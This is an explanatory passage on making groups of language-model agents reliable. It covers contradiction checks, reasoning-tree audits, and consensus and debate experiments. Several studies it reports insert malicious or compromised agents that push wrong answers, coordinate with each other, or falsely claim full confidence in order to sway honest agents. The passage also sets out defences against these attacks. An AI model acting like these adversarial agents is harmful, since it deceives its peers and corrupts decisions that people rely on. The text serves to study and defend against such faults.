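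Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the correct answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In these tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check showed, without any labels, that at least 11% were false. The check cannot detect errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

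When a problem is solved by a chain of reasoning, a program can examine the steps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that checks the points where the members' solutions diverge. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority right, the method chose the right answer 65% of the time. An ordinary language-model judge did so 7% of the time, and a majority vote by definition never does. Where the majority was right, the method kept the correct answer 97% of the time. On these figures, the method corrects more answers than it spoils if there is at least one such wrong majority for every 24 correct ones.

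### Members that read each other's answers

A lone informed member can also prevail by explaining its answer to the others before they decide. But discussion also gives a faulty member influence beyond its own vote. In the earlier example of four members that are each correct 70% of the time and a fifth that is always wrong, a vote on separate answers is correct 65% of the time. If the four read the fifth member's answer first, and each one that would have been correct has a 20% chance of switching to the wrong answer, the majority is correct only 41% of the time, although the fifth member still has one vote.

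In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can agree on a number. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it announced a number with a reason and read the others' announcements. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

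Even without a faulty agent, only 42% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67% of its runs and the smaller model in 16%. Larger groups succeeded less often. Telling the larger model's agents that malicious agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75% to 59%.

Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. A single malicious agent was enough to make successful agreement collapse. In most failed runs the group never settled on a number, and the malicious agent seldom steered it to a wrong one. Six votes out of nine were enough to stop, so the malicious agent could not block a decision with its own vote. The damage came from the effect of its messages on the honest agents. If each agent instead submits its number once and a program takes the median, the group gets one number immediately, and one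 malicious agent can only move it between the two middle honest values. The experiment used one family of fairly small models and 25 runs for each set-up, so it does not establish how stronger agents would behave.

Discussions about questions with a correct answer seem harder to disrupt. In *MADBench* (2026), at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the correct answer switched to a wrong one. In the example above, switching at that rate would lower the majority's accuracy only from 65% to 61%. Attackers did the most damage when they cooperated. Three compromised agents achieved their aim in 28% of cases when they pushed the same wrong answer, and in 11% when they acted independently. The results probably differ from those of the number game because an honest agent can check an argument about a fact, but has no reason to prefer one arbitrary number to another.

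Discussion can correct a wrong majority or overturn a correct one. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) counts both kinds of change by comparing the majority before and after a debate. This requires a record of every member's first answer, which can also be used for a separate vote if the discussion goes badly.

### Remedies for a faulty speaker

Some systems give more weight to agents that report high confidence. A faulty agent can exploit this by always reporting 100%. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let each agent score the others itself.

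1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It reads the other agents' answers and scores them in the same way.
3. It drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. F is the number of bad agents that the system should withstand.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats from step 2.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one based on self-reported confidence. In each test, seven agents held six rounds of discussion. The first test used 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversarial one that reported full confidence in its wrong answers. Under self-reported confidence, most of the honest agents ended up wrong on every problem. With the new method, most were correct on 77% to 83% of the problems, depending on which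 agents could communicate.

The second test used problems from another competition, with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversarial ones. Each Sol agent solved every problem on its own. After discussion, their accuracy fell to 10% under self-reported confidence and to 93% with the new method. A plain vote on the first answers would have been correct every time, four to three, so even the best discussion method did worse in this test than voting without discussion.

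On 500 mathematics problems, with smaller models, the new method helped weak agents more than strong ones. It raised the weak agents' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the strong agents' from 68% to about 71%. A discussion of six rounds among seven agents takes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven when the agents vote separately. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct answers and discard them. They tested only one kind of attack.
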